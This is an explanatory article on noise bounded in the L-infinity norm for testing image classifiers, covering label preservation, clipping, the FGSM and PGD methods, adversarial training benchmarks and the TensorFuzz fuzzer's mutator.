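# Noise bounded in the L-infinity norm, and whether a test input keeps its class

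## Seeds, true labels and the L-infinity bound

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck", or one of the ten digits. Engineers usually make one by training a neural network on pictures that people have already labelled. To find its mistakes, they want many more test pictures than anybody has labelled, so they often take a labelled picture, add noise to it, and assume that the noisy copy still shows the same thing. To support that assumption, they let no pixel change by more than a small fixed amount. Mathematicians call this limit a bound on the L-infinity norm of the noise. The bound is easy to state and takes little computation to enforce, but whether it keeps a picture in its class depends on the picture and on the amount of change allowed.

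### Two labels for one picture

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write a grey image of h by w pixels as hw numbers between 0 and 1, one brightness per pixel. A colour image takes 3hw numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Images in MNIST, a standard practice dataset of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space with 784 coordinates. Noise is another list of the same length, added to the image coordinate by coordinate.

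The network turns the list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. The true label is the class that people would give the picture, whatever the model predicts. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write f(x) for the predicted label of an input x and O(x) for the true one. O stands for "oracle", an idealised human labeller, which may also return a garbage class for inputs that nobody could label. The model has no garbage class. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a classifier of animal pictures will label a picture of a car as some animal and raise no error.

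Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, count a test as failed when the predicted label differs from the true one. But the true label comes from O, which exists only as human judgement. If anyone had O as a program, nobody would need to train f. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and paying people to label every new input costs too much.

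The usual workaround starts with a seed, an input whose class is already known. The tester changes the seed in a way that is supposed to be label-preserving, meaning that the true label stays the same. The seed's label then serves as the expected answer for the new input, so a computer can do the check with one comparison. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) limits its random noise so that the results are "still plausibly of the same 'class'" as the seed.

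If the noise changes an input's true label, the test can give the wrong result. Suppose the noise has turned a 3 into a 5. The test still counts "3" as correct, so it records a fault if the model rightly answers "5" and a pass if it wrongly answers "3". The false alarm wastes time, but a person who looks at the picture will notice it. The false pass is worse because nobody rechecks tests that passed.

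### The size of a change

A norm boils a whole list of changes down to one number. Three are in common use for images, and Carlini and Wagner define all of them. L0 is the number of coordinates that changed at all. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up, take the root. L-infinity is the size of the largest single change, whatever the other coordinates do. Here they are for two different changes to a picture of four pixels:

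| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The odd name comes from a general formula, ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which gives L2 at p = 2. As p grows, the largest entry drowns out the rest. For the first change in the table the formula gives 0.5 at p = 2, about 0.428 at p = 4 and about 0.402 at p = 10, and it closes in on 0.4. (L0 is a norm in name only, because doubling a change does not double the count.)

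The L-infinity ball of radius ε around a seed x is the set of all inputs whose coordinates each differ from the seed's by at most ε. Each coordinate can independently take any value from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, so despite its name the ball is a box. With two coordinates it is a square of side 2ε, with three a cube, and with 784 a hypercube. In any dimension, it is easy to check whether an input is in the ball by comparing each coordinate with its interval.

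Because the L-infinity bound defines a box, it limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change at once. With ε = 0.1 on a 28-by-28 digit, the bound forbids turning a single pixel from black to white, since that pixel would change by 1. It allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.1 each, up or down, even though this moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, compared with 1 for the forbidden change.

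### The same radius on different scales

The size of change a radius allows depends on the scale of the inputs. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level. Dividing by 255 gives inputs from 0 to 1, and a radius of 8/255 on that scale, about 0.031, lets each value move by up to 8 grey levels. Some networks instead take inputs from −1 to 1, which one gets by doubling the 0-to-1 value and subtracting 1. The subtracted 1s cancel when one compares two inputs, so the difference between them doubles and the same 8 grey levels become 16/255. To convert ε between ranges, one multiplies it by the width of the new range and divides by the width of the old one.

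Researchers have never settled on one scale for reporting the size of the noise. Carlini and Wagner report distances on a scale of 0 to 1, while *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) gives every ε in grey levels. *Foolbox* (2017) presents a Python toolbox that divides each coordinate by the width of the allowed range before measuring anything, so its measurements don't depend on the scale. Anyone who copies "8/255" into code whose inputs run from −1 to 1 is testing at 4 grey levels, half the intended strength, and the output will not show the mistake.

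### Two kinds of clipping

Random noise can exceed the L-infinity bound ε, so the tester has to clip it. Ball clipping limits each coordinate's change from the seed to at most ε, but it can leave pixels darker than black or brighter than white. Range clipping prevents this by limiting each coordinate to the interval in which the training inputs lie, but it doesn't keep the input close to the seed, so the tester needs both. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely used software library, defines them as separate functions.

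Write [a, b] for the training range. A coordinate that has been through both clippings must lie in both intervals at once, that is, in

[max(a, x − ε), min(b, x + ε)].

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) combines both steps in one equation for grey levels, with a = 0 and b = 255, and gives the same interval.

Programs differ in whether they clip first to the allowed range or to the L-infinity limit. Odena and Goodfellow clip to the training range after the mutation. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) clipped to 0–255 first and then to the L-infinity limit. The order makes no difference as long as the seed lies in the range. Suppose the noisy value z is above x. The lower ends of both intervals are at or below x, so only the upper ends can change z, and the result in either order is the smallest of z, x + ε and b.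 If z is below x, the result is the largest of z, x − ε and a.

The condition on the seed matters. With a range of 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 and a seed value of 1.2, no value satisfies both limits. If noise has moved the seed value to 1.25, clipping to the ball and then to the range gives 1.0, which is too far from the seed. Clipping in the opposite order gives 1.1, which is outside the range. Such seeds should not occur, but they do when someone has mixed up two scales.

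Here is a complete case with four pixels on a 0-to-1 scale and ε = 0.10:

| Seed | Noise | Sum | After ball clipping | After range clipping | Allowed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| 0.95 | +0.09 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

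The test input is (0.00, 1.00, 0.60, 0.20). Only the third pixel needed ball clipping. The noise on the fourth was exactly at the ε limit, so that pixel needed no clipping. Range clipping moved the first two pixels back towards their seed values. It can only move a value in that direction, so it never breaks the ε limit.

The first pixel did not change, because it was already black and a black pixel can only get lighter. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes the opposite case: at a pixel value of 1, clipping leaves a change of zero or less. The clipped noise therefore starts to resemble the picture underneath, and the experimenters left this clipping out so as not to mistake that resemblance for a finding. The effect is large for a digit on a black background, where about half of the background pixels stay unchanged if the noise is as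 likely to be negative as positive.

*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses this recipe. Its fuzzer (a tool that tests by repeated random mutation) perturbs a seed and then projects the result back onto the permitted region.

### What the tester assumes

Everything up to this point is arithmetic that a program can check. The main assumption, which concerns human judgment, is that every point of the ball has the seed's true label. In symbols, O(x′) = O(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

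Dunn and colleagues define a "similarity constraint" as a condition on the change to an input that guarantees its true label stays the same. They say that for pixel noise, testers typically use the constraint that the norm is no larger than some hand-picked ε. This bound doesn't provide the guarantee by itself, because a limit such as "the largest change is at most 0.1" contains no information about what the pictures show. The guarantee has to come from facts about the pictures.

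Tramèr and colleagues define ε\*(x) as the size of the smallest change to an input x that gives it a different true class. The tester's assumption requires ε to be smaller than ε\*(x) for every seed x. It also requires that no point in the ball belongs to the garbage class, which ε\*(x) does not cover. The assumption is trivially true at ε = 0. It must fail by ε = 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, because every pixel of every seed can then reach 0.5, so every ball contains the same blank mid-grey picture. The value of ε between these two at which the assumption starts to fail depends on the dataset and the seed.

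A better measure of distance probably wouldn't settle the matter. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could then label any new input by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. This result doesn't invalidate the tester's rule, which requires much less than alignment. The rule requires only that one particular small box around each seed contain no inputs from other classes.

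How much it matters that every point in the box keeps the seed's class depends on how the test point is chosen. Random noise, drawn without regard to the model or the class, may never land on the few points where the class changes. A worst-case perturbation comes from a search for the most harmful point in the box, and that search might find one of these rare exceptions. Testers can also tolerate some exceptions. Dunn and colleagues built a generator that alters features such as shape and texture instead of single pixels, and people judged that around 80% of its tests kept the seed's label. Dunn and colleagues considered that high enough for revealing faults, but it would be a poor basis for reporting a failure rate, since up to one expected answer in five would be wrong.

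### Two neighbouring claims

People often confuse the assumption that a perturbed input keeps its true label with the claim that nobody can see the perturbation. An invisible change must preserve the label, because the label is whatever people would say it is, but a visible change can preserve it too. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) separates indistinguishable changes from content-preserving ones, and illustrates the latter with a pirated stream of a boxing match. The pirate crops the video to get past a copyright filter, and viewers notice but don't mind, since it is still the same match. The L-infinity norm is also a poor measure of visibility. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but a large one in L-infinity and the other Lp norms. They add that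 the perturbations in then-recent papers were usually big enough to see, so at radii of that size the assumption cannot rest on invisibility.

The other claim, that the prediction stays the same, can be false even when the true label does not change. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made the network Inception v3 misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a difference of one grey level that no person could see. Inputs altered on purpose to make a model misclassify them are called adversarial examples.

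One can sometimes prove that a model's prediction is constant around an input. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, use the robust radius, which is the radius of the largest L-infinity ball around an input in which the model's prediction stays the same, or zero if the model misclassifies the input itself. Computing this radius exactly is intractable for standard networks, so researchers prove a lower bound, and such a proof is called a certificate. Zhang and colleagues' network has certificates at ε = 8/255 for 35.42% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

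That definition uses the true label only at the seed. Everywhere else in the ball, it compares the model's answer with its answer at the centre. So if a certificate reaches further than ε\*(x), the ball contains an input whose true class has changed, and the certificate proves that the model misclassifies it. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input an invariance adversarial example.

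## The fast gradient sign method: where the per-pixel limit came from

The per-pixel limit comes from research on attacks, not from software testing. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier change its answer by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice, and they named such pictures adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit Battista Biggio's group with finding the weakness independently. Szegedy's group assumed that so small a change could not turn one object into another. They searched for each example with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, which needed a lot of computation, and they measured the changes in the L2 norm.

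Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a one-line formula and L2 with L-infinity. They chose the new norm because digital images have limited precision. An image file often stores 8 bits per pixel value, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier therefore should not respond to a change that is smaller than this at every pixel. For problems with well-separated classes, they expect a classifier to assign the same class to x and x + η whenever ‖η‖∞ < ε, where ε is small enough for the sensor or the storage to discard. L-infinity suits this argument because rounding treats each pixel separately, regardless of how many others changed.

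*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes this as an idealised assumption that changes smaller than the pixels' precision are guaranteed to keep the true class. For changes that small, the guarantee is nearly trivial. If a pixel starts exactly on a grey level and moves by less than half a level, rounding restores it, so the saved picture is unchanged. But the argument only covers changes of up to about one grey level. It doesn't justify a radius of 8 grey levels, and Goodfellow and colleagues needed a different argument for their radius of about 64.

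### One step along the sign of the gradient

The formula starts from the cost J(θ, x, y), the number that training tries to reduce. It is large when a model with weights θ gives the correct label y a low score on the input x. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for each pixel, how fast the cost would rise if that pixel became brighter. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, ignores the sizes of these numbers and uses only their signs:

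x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Suppose a three-pixel image has the gradient (0.02, −0.5, 0.001) and ε is 0.1. The noise is then (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1). If the loss were exactly linear, it would rise by 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.5 + 0.001) = 0.0521. No other change within the limit could raise it further, because each pixel adds its own term to the sum and has already moved as far as it can. The third pixel barely affects the loss, but it still moves by the full 0.1 because doing so doesn't increase the L-infinity norm. The result is always a corner of the box, at least until range clipping, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as the usual last step.

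Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training performs at every step. This required so little computation that researchers could produce adversarial examples by the thousands.

The paper's best-known picture shows a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. GoogLeNet, an image-classification network, labelled the original "panda" with about 58% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with about 99%. The radius was 0.007, which Goodfellow and colleagues say corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. This roughly fits inputs scaled from −1 to 1, where one grey level is 0.0078. Goodfellow later added in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was made to 32-bit numbers and was too small to alter the published 8-bit picture. The precision argument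 therefore applies, and the altered copy's true label is still "panda".

The other results used much larger changes:

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate on altered images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (one linear layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

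The CIFAR-10 radius isn't comparable with the others because those images were rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, and the noise is easy to see.

Goodfellow and colleagues defend this radius in a footnote. They write that MNIST images are essentially binary, with each pixel recording roughly "ink" or "no ink". A change of at most 0.25 leaves a black pixel at 0.25 or below and a white one at 0.75 or above, so the two kinds stay far apart. They add that people can read such images without difficulty. The tester's rule needs this sort of fact about the pictures, and it does not carry over to photographs, where intermediate greys have meaning. They report no count of readers or errors.

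### Why small changes add up and random ones mostly cancel

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the attack's success to models being too linear. Take a linear score, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with one weight per pixel. (A choice between two classes depends on the difference between their scores, which is linear too.) Noise η changes the score by Σwᵢηᵢ. With every |ηᵢ| at most ε, the largest possible change comes from giving each ηᵢ the sign of its weight, and it equals

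ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The L1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If these average m over n pixels, the worst case is εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of pixels while the limit ε on each pixel stays the same.

Now draw each ηᵢ at random, uniformly between −ε and ε and independently of the others. Its mean is 0 and its variance is ε²/3. The variances of independent terms add, so the change in the score has variance (ε²/3)Σwᵢ², and its standard deviation is

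ε‖w‖₂/√3.

For an MNIST-sized picture with 784 equal weights of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, ‖w‖₁ is 7.84 and the worst-case change is 0.784. The L2 norm ‖w‖₂ is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28, so the change under random noise has a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the worst case is about 48 times that. Even half the worst-case change is practically impossible by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent bounded quantities, puts the probability of a change that large in a given direction below exp(−98), or less than one in 10⁴².

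With n equal weights the ratio is √(3n), which is 96 for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 coordinates. Random noise rarely moves a score that depends on so many coordinates. Equal weights give the largest ratio. If the score depends on a single coordinate, the ratio is only √3, or about 1.7, and random noise does nearly as much harm as a deliberate attack.

Range clipping weakens the cancellation. At a black pixel it removes the negative half of the noise, so the average change rises from 0 to ε/4. If all 784 pixels in the example were black, clipped noise with ε = 0.1 would raise the score by 0.196 on average, twelve times the standard deviation just calculated. Real classifiers have both positive and negative weights, which cancel much of this shift, but a score that responds to overall brightness will still rise on any dark picture.

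Goodfellow and colleagues compared random and worst-case noise by training on each. A maxout network trained normally misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. Adding uniform random noise during training left the error at 90.4%, and randomly adding +ε or −ε to each pixel left it at 86.2%. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%. The images with random noise had hardly included the inputs that the network gets wrong. Twelve years later, Brau and colleagues drew the same distinction, noting that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless the noise is large.

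When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on altered images, they made the same assumption as testers, that an altered image keeps its original class. They describe the procedure as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic that copies labels from nearby points. The FGSM image of a 3 goes into the training set labelled as a 3, without anyone checking it.

### From a model's score to a person's judgement

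The derivation is about a model's score, and nobody has a list of weights for human readers with which to repeat it. It therefore applies to the tester's assumption about people only as far as human judgement also depends on sums over many pixels. That is plausible for a bold pen stroke, because the reader sees a bright patch dozens of pixels large and independent noise averages out over the patch. It is less so for a thin gap between two strokes or a distant object a few pixels wide. Strong noise can also make a picture unreadable without pushing it towards any other class, and the derivation does not rule this out because it only concerns the direction of the change.

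Lecture slides by Goodfellow (2016) compare three perturbations that all have an L2 norm of 3.96. Arulraj's *Adversarial Training* (2019), a set of course slides based on Goodfellow's lecture, repeats the comparison and labels the outcomes. One perturbation changes the true class, a random one does not, and another turns the input into "rubbish", an image that belongs to no class. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often random noise preserves the class. They do show that a perturbation of fixed length can preserve or destroy the true class depending on its direction, for people as well as for models.

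### Why a cap on each pixel and not a total budget

On his slide, Goodfellow also calls 3.96 small and writes, "We typically use 7". Seven is the L2 length of a change that moves all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.25. So a change of length 7 can leave a digit legible if it is spread evenly over the pixels, even though a change of length 3.96 can turn one digit into another.

An L2 limit doesn't control how the change is distributed across pixels. An L-infinity limit of ε = 0.1 allows a change with an L2 length of up to 2.8. An attacker limited only by that L2 length could instead turn seven pixels completely from black (no ink) to white (ink), since √7 is about 2.65, and this might close a small gap in a stroke. At ε = 0.25 the corresponding L2 limit is 7, which allows 49 such pixels, enough to draw a new stroke two pixels wide and 24 long. The per-pixel limit rules this out because no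 pixel can go from black to white, however few others change.

Carlini and Wagner credit Goodfellow and his co-authors with arguing that L-infinity is the optimal distance. David Warde-Farley and Goodfellow set out this argument in a 2016 book chapter. Carlini and Wagner don't take a side, because no distance in use matches human perception perfectly. But an observation by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) fits the argument. They attacked an MNIST network with L2 changes of length 4.5 and noted that some of the resulting images could confuse even a person. Their L-infinity radius of 0.3 permits L2 lengths up to 8.4.

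*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that people respond to the number of changed pixels as well as to the largest change, which is another reason not to treat the L-infinity norm as a measure of visibility. This objection matters less for the true label, since a uniform change in brightness may be obvious and still leave every outline in place. But an L-infinity attacker can also darken a stroke while brightening its surroundings, because the cap limits only the size of each pixel's change and not its sign.

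In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat measured how much a cap on each coordinate weakens an L1 attack. An L1 attack has a budget for the sum of all changes, and it tends to concentrate those changes on a few pixels. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 4, enough to move four coordinates from one end of the scale to the other. They kept this budget, added a cap on every coordinate, and tightened the cap until the attack lost more than 5% of its original success rate.

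In all 18 combinations of attack, ordinary model and dataset, the attack kept at least 95% of its success rate under some cap of 32/255 or tighter, and the median kept was 97%. One attack on a CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 96.04% of images without a cap and on 92.65% with a cap of 16/255. The median largest change fell by 80%, while the changes spread over nearly three times as many coordinates. Results varied more for models trained to resist attacks, so no single cap suits every model.

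These attacks evidently don't need large changes at single pixels to fool an ordinary model. Large local changes are also the ones that can redraw part of a picture, so removing them barely weakens the attack and should protect the label. Shirian and colleagues did not test with people whether it protects the label. They used two learned measures of image distance, and they say that a lower distance is not evidence that people can't see the change.

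### Projected gradient descent

FGSM takes one step in a direction that it calculates at the seed. If the cost curves inside the ball, that direction may be poor by the time the step ends. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. Beginning at a random point in the ball, it repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

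where L is the cost, α is the length of a step and Π is projection, meaning a move to the nearest permitted point. For a box, projection is simply ball clipping, coordinate by coordinate. Range clipping belongs in the same place, and the two together limit each pixel to the interval given in the previous section.

Two pixels from a CIFAR-10 image show the procedure, in grey levels with ε = 8 and α = 2:

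| Stage | Pixel with seed value 100 (allowed: 92 to 108) | Pixel with seed value 252 (allowed: 244 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 105 | 249 |
| Step 1 | 107 | 251 |
| Step 2 | 109, clipped to the ball: 108 | 253 |
| Step 3 | gradient changes sign: 106 | 255 |
| Step 4 | 104 | 257, clipped to the range: 255 |

The first pixel reversed direction at step 3 because changes to other pixels had altered its gradient. FGSM cannot make such a correction because it computes the gradient only once.

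The clipping should happen inside the loop. Shirian and colleagues found that their in-loop projection preserved up to 88 percentage points more of an L1 attack's success than clipping the finished attack did. Late clipping discards part of the change after the search has ended, when it can no longer make up for the loss elsewhere.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five examples per dataset. The runs ended at different points but with very similar loss values, so they conjecture that no method relying on gradients alone will do much better. They acknowledge that an isolated, much worse point could still exist, so PGD can't certify that it has found the worst case.

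The same search can serve as a way of training. For each image, the trainer runs PGD to find a harmful point in the ball, then adjusts the weights to reduce the cost at that point, using the seed's label:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. Because y stays fixed while δ varies, the formula treats every point in the ball as having the seed's true label. If some points belong to another class, training teaches the model a wrong answer wherever PGD reaches one of them.

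### How 0.3 and 8/255 became customary

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale and ran 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 they set ε = 8 grey levels and ran 7 steps of 2. Their trained networks classified these shares of the test images correctly:

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, same number of steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
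| Strongest PGD test | 89.3% | 45.8% |

An MNIST network of the same design, trained only on ordinary images, scored 99.2% without noise and 6.4% under FGSM. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited other researchers to attack the networks.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" aims for permitted changes that capture perceptual similarity, and it calls better measures of that similarity an important direction for future research. It presents 0.3 and 8 as experimental settings, without studying how people label images at those radii. It does explain why much larger radii make no sense. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, where every ball contains the same uniform grey image, so the reported accuracy could only mean that the earlier paper's attack was weak.

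*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports trying to retrain the MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0 and failing at every radius above 0.3. It attributes the failures to the distortion being clearly visible at those sizes. So 0.3 is roughly the largest radius at which this training worked on this network. The result doesn't settle whether digits keep their true label up to 0.3.

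In early 2018, *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* already cited robustness within 0.3 and 8/255 as the claim that attackers had to test. Later researchers had a practical reason to keep these values, because accuracies at different radii cannot be compared. RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist attacks, fixes the radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models and 38 CIFAR-100 models in the RobustBench rankings at 8/255.

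RobustBench reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly both before and after an attack within the ball. The attack is AutoAttack, a set of four methods that need no manual tuning. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16, a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, as first on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 74% in 2024. In the March 2026 ranking that *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces, a smaller WideResNet from 2021 has 66.10% robust accuracy and 88.74% accuracy on unaltered images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a much lower robust accuracy, 50.45%, for a small network trained with little compute.

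The leading model therefore still fails on roughly a quarter of the test images at a radius in use since 2017. But any answer other than the seed's label counts as an error. If the ball around a photograph contains a picture that people would put in another class, a model that always agreed with people would be marked wrong on that photograph, so even a perfect classifier may score below 100%.

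## TensorFuzz: bounded random noise as a test generator

The fast gradient sign method limits how much an attacker can change each pixel. In 2018 Odena and Goodfellow used the same limit in a testing tool, TensorFuzz. It adds random noise to known pictures, runs the results through a neural network and looks for failures of a kind the tester has described beforehand. They wanted to find failures that occur only on rare inputs, which an ordinary test set is likely to miss. In 2019 they published a second version with Catherine Olsson and David Andersen. It adds property-based testing, in which the tester states a property that a function should have and a program generates inputs to check it.

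### Keeping the mutants that do something new

A coverage-guided fuzzer tests a program with randomly altered inputs and records which parts of the program each input reaches. It picks an input from a collection called the corpus, alters it, and runs the program on the result. If the altered input sends the program down a new path, for instance by changing the outcome of an if-statement, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and may alter it again later. Odena and Goodfellow modeled TensorFuzz on AFL and libFuzzer, two popular fuzzers of this kind for ordinary software.

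A fuzzer needs far fewer tries if it keeps partial successes. Suppose a program crashes on exactly one four-byte input and checks the bytes one after another. A blind guess has one chance in about 4.3 billion of finding that input. Now suppose a fuzzer always builds on its best input so far, setting one random byte to a random value per try. It passes each check after about 1,000 tries on average, so it needs about 4,000 in all.

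Neural networks don't fit this scheme well because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so the computer runs nearly the same lines of code for every picture. Earlier researchers therefore measured "neuron coverage" instead, counting a neuron as covered once some input gives it a positive value. But Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random MNIST test images already cover close to 100% of a classifier's neurons, which leaves almost no coverage for further inputs to add.

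For each input in the corpus, TensorFuzz stores a list of activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. For each mutant, it finds the nearest stored list and measures the straight-line distance to the mutant's own list. If the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the mutant counts as new coverage and joins the corpus. Suppose the tester tracks the scores of a network's three classes, the threshold is 1, and the only stored list is (2, 0, 1). A mutant with scores (2.3, 0.4, 1) is at a distance of 0.5 and adds no coverage, while one with (2, 3, 1) is at a distance of 3 and is added to the corpus.

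Finding the exact nearest neighbour in a large collection is slow, so TensorFuzz uses an approximate search. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from tracking only the final class scores, or only the layer before them. The threshold applies to the distance between activations, whereas ε limits how much the pixels can change. Two pictures with similar pixels may still produce very different activations.

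*DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) describes a coverage criterion as a division of all possible inputs into groups, where a group is covered once the tests include one of its members. TensorFuzz adds a new neighbourhood whenever a mutant's activations are far enough from the existing ones, rather than working through a predefined list of groups. This spreads the tests over many kinds of network behaviour, but the distance between activations doesn't measure whether people would still see the same digit.

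### From the corpus to a test case

The corpus begins with one or more seeds. TensorFuzz accepts only inputs that are valid in a formal sense, which for pictures means the right size, the right shape and pixel values in the same interval as the dataset's. A component called the input chooser then picks the next element to mutate. Odena and Goodfellow found that picking uniformly at random worked acceptably, but they settled on a faster rule that favours recent additions. At time t, the probability of choosing element cₖ is

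p(cₖ, t) = exp(tₖ − t) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ − t),

where tₖ is the time at which cₖ joined the corpus. The factor exp(−t) appears in every term and cancels, so an element loses its advantage only when newer ones arrive, however long that takes. If the corpus gains one element per unit of time, the newest has a 63% chance of selection, the one before it 23% and the next 9%.

This rule makes for long lines of descent. With one seed and one addition per unit of time, the hundredth addition is on average more than 60 generations away from the seed. Under uniform choice it would be about five generations away. (Favouring recent inputs may not be the best policy: *DeepHunter* (2019), which presents a competing fuzzer, reports that choosing for diversity matters more, both for coverage and for finding defects.)

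The mutator makes a batch of altered copies, which the network processes together because graphics processors handle batches efficiently. TensorFuzz adds a copy to the corpus if it passes the coverage check, and to the list of test cases if it satisfies the objective function, which the tester writes. A copy can pass either check without passing the other. The objective might be that the output contains an invalid number, or that two networks give different answers.

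In a simple search for misclassifications, the objective would be to find an input whose predicted label differs from the seed's label. The mutator limits the noise in the L-infinity norm to keep the seed's label valid for the mutated input.

### The mutator

Odena and Goodfellow offer two mutations for images. The simpler one adds white noise, an independent random change to each pixel, with the same user-set variance for every pixel. The other also adds white noise but limits the L-infinity norm of the mutant's total difference from "the original element from which it is descended". They recommend the limit when a tester wants inputs that meet the objective "but are still plausibly of the same 'class'" as the seed. After either mutation, TensorFuzz clips the image to the range of the training inputs.

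White noise needs the limit because its variance doesn't cap any single change. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, on pixels from 0 to 1, about 4.6% of the changes will exceed 0.4 in size, or about 36 of the 784 pixels in a digit. Discarding every picture that breaks the limit would leave almost none, since the chance that all 784 changes stay within 0.4 is less than one in 10¹⁵. Ball clipping instead cuts the oversized changes back to the limit and keeps the rest of the mutant.

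### Measuring from the seed

A mutant in the corpus may be many generations removed from its seed, so it matters which picture the limit refers to. The following table traces one black pixel through three mutations with a limit of 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Generation | Noise | Pixel, if the limit applies to the distance from the parent | Pixel, if the limit applies to the distance from the seed |
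|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | +0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65, clipped to the ball: 0.40 |
| 3 | +0.38 | 1.03, clipped to the range: 1.00 | 0.78, clipped to the ball: 0.40 |

No step in the third column exceeds 0.4, yet the pixel goes from black to white in three generations. If the noise is uniform between −0.4 and 0.4, a given black pixel has about one chance in 400 of changing that quickly. But a search runs for more than three generations. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.23 per generation, so without clipping, the total after twenty generations would have a standard deviation of about 1.03, more than the whole distance from black to white. Little of the seed would be left in the picture, so the seed's label would no longer indicate the picture's class.

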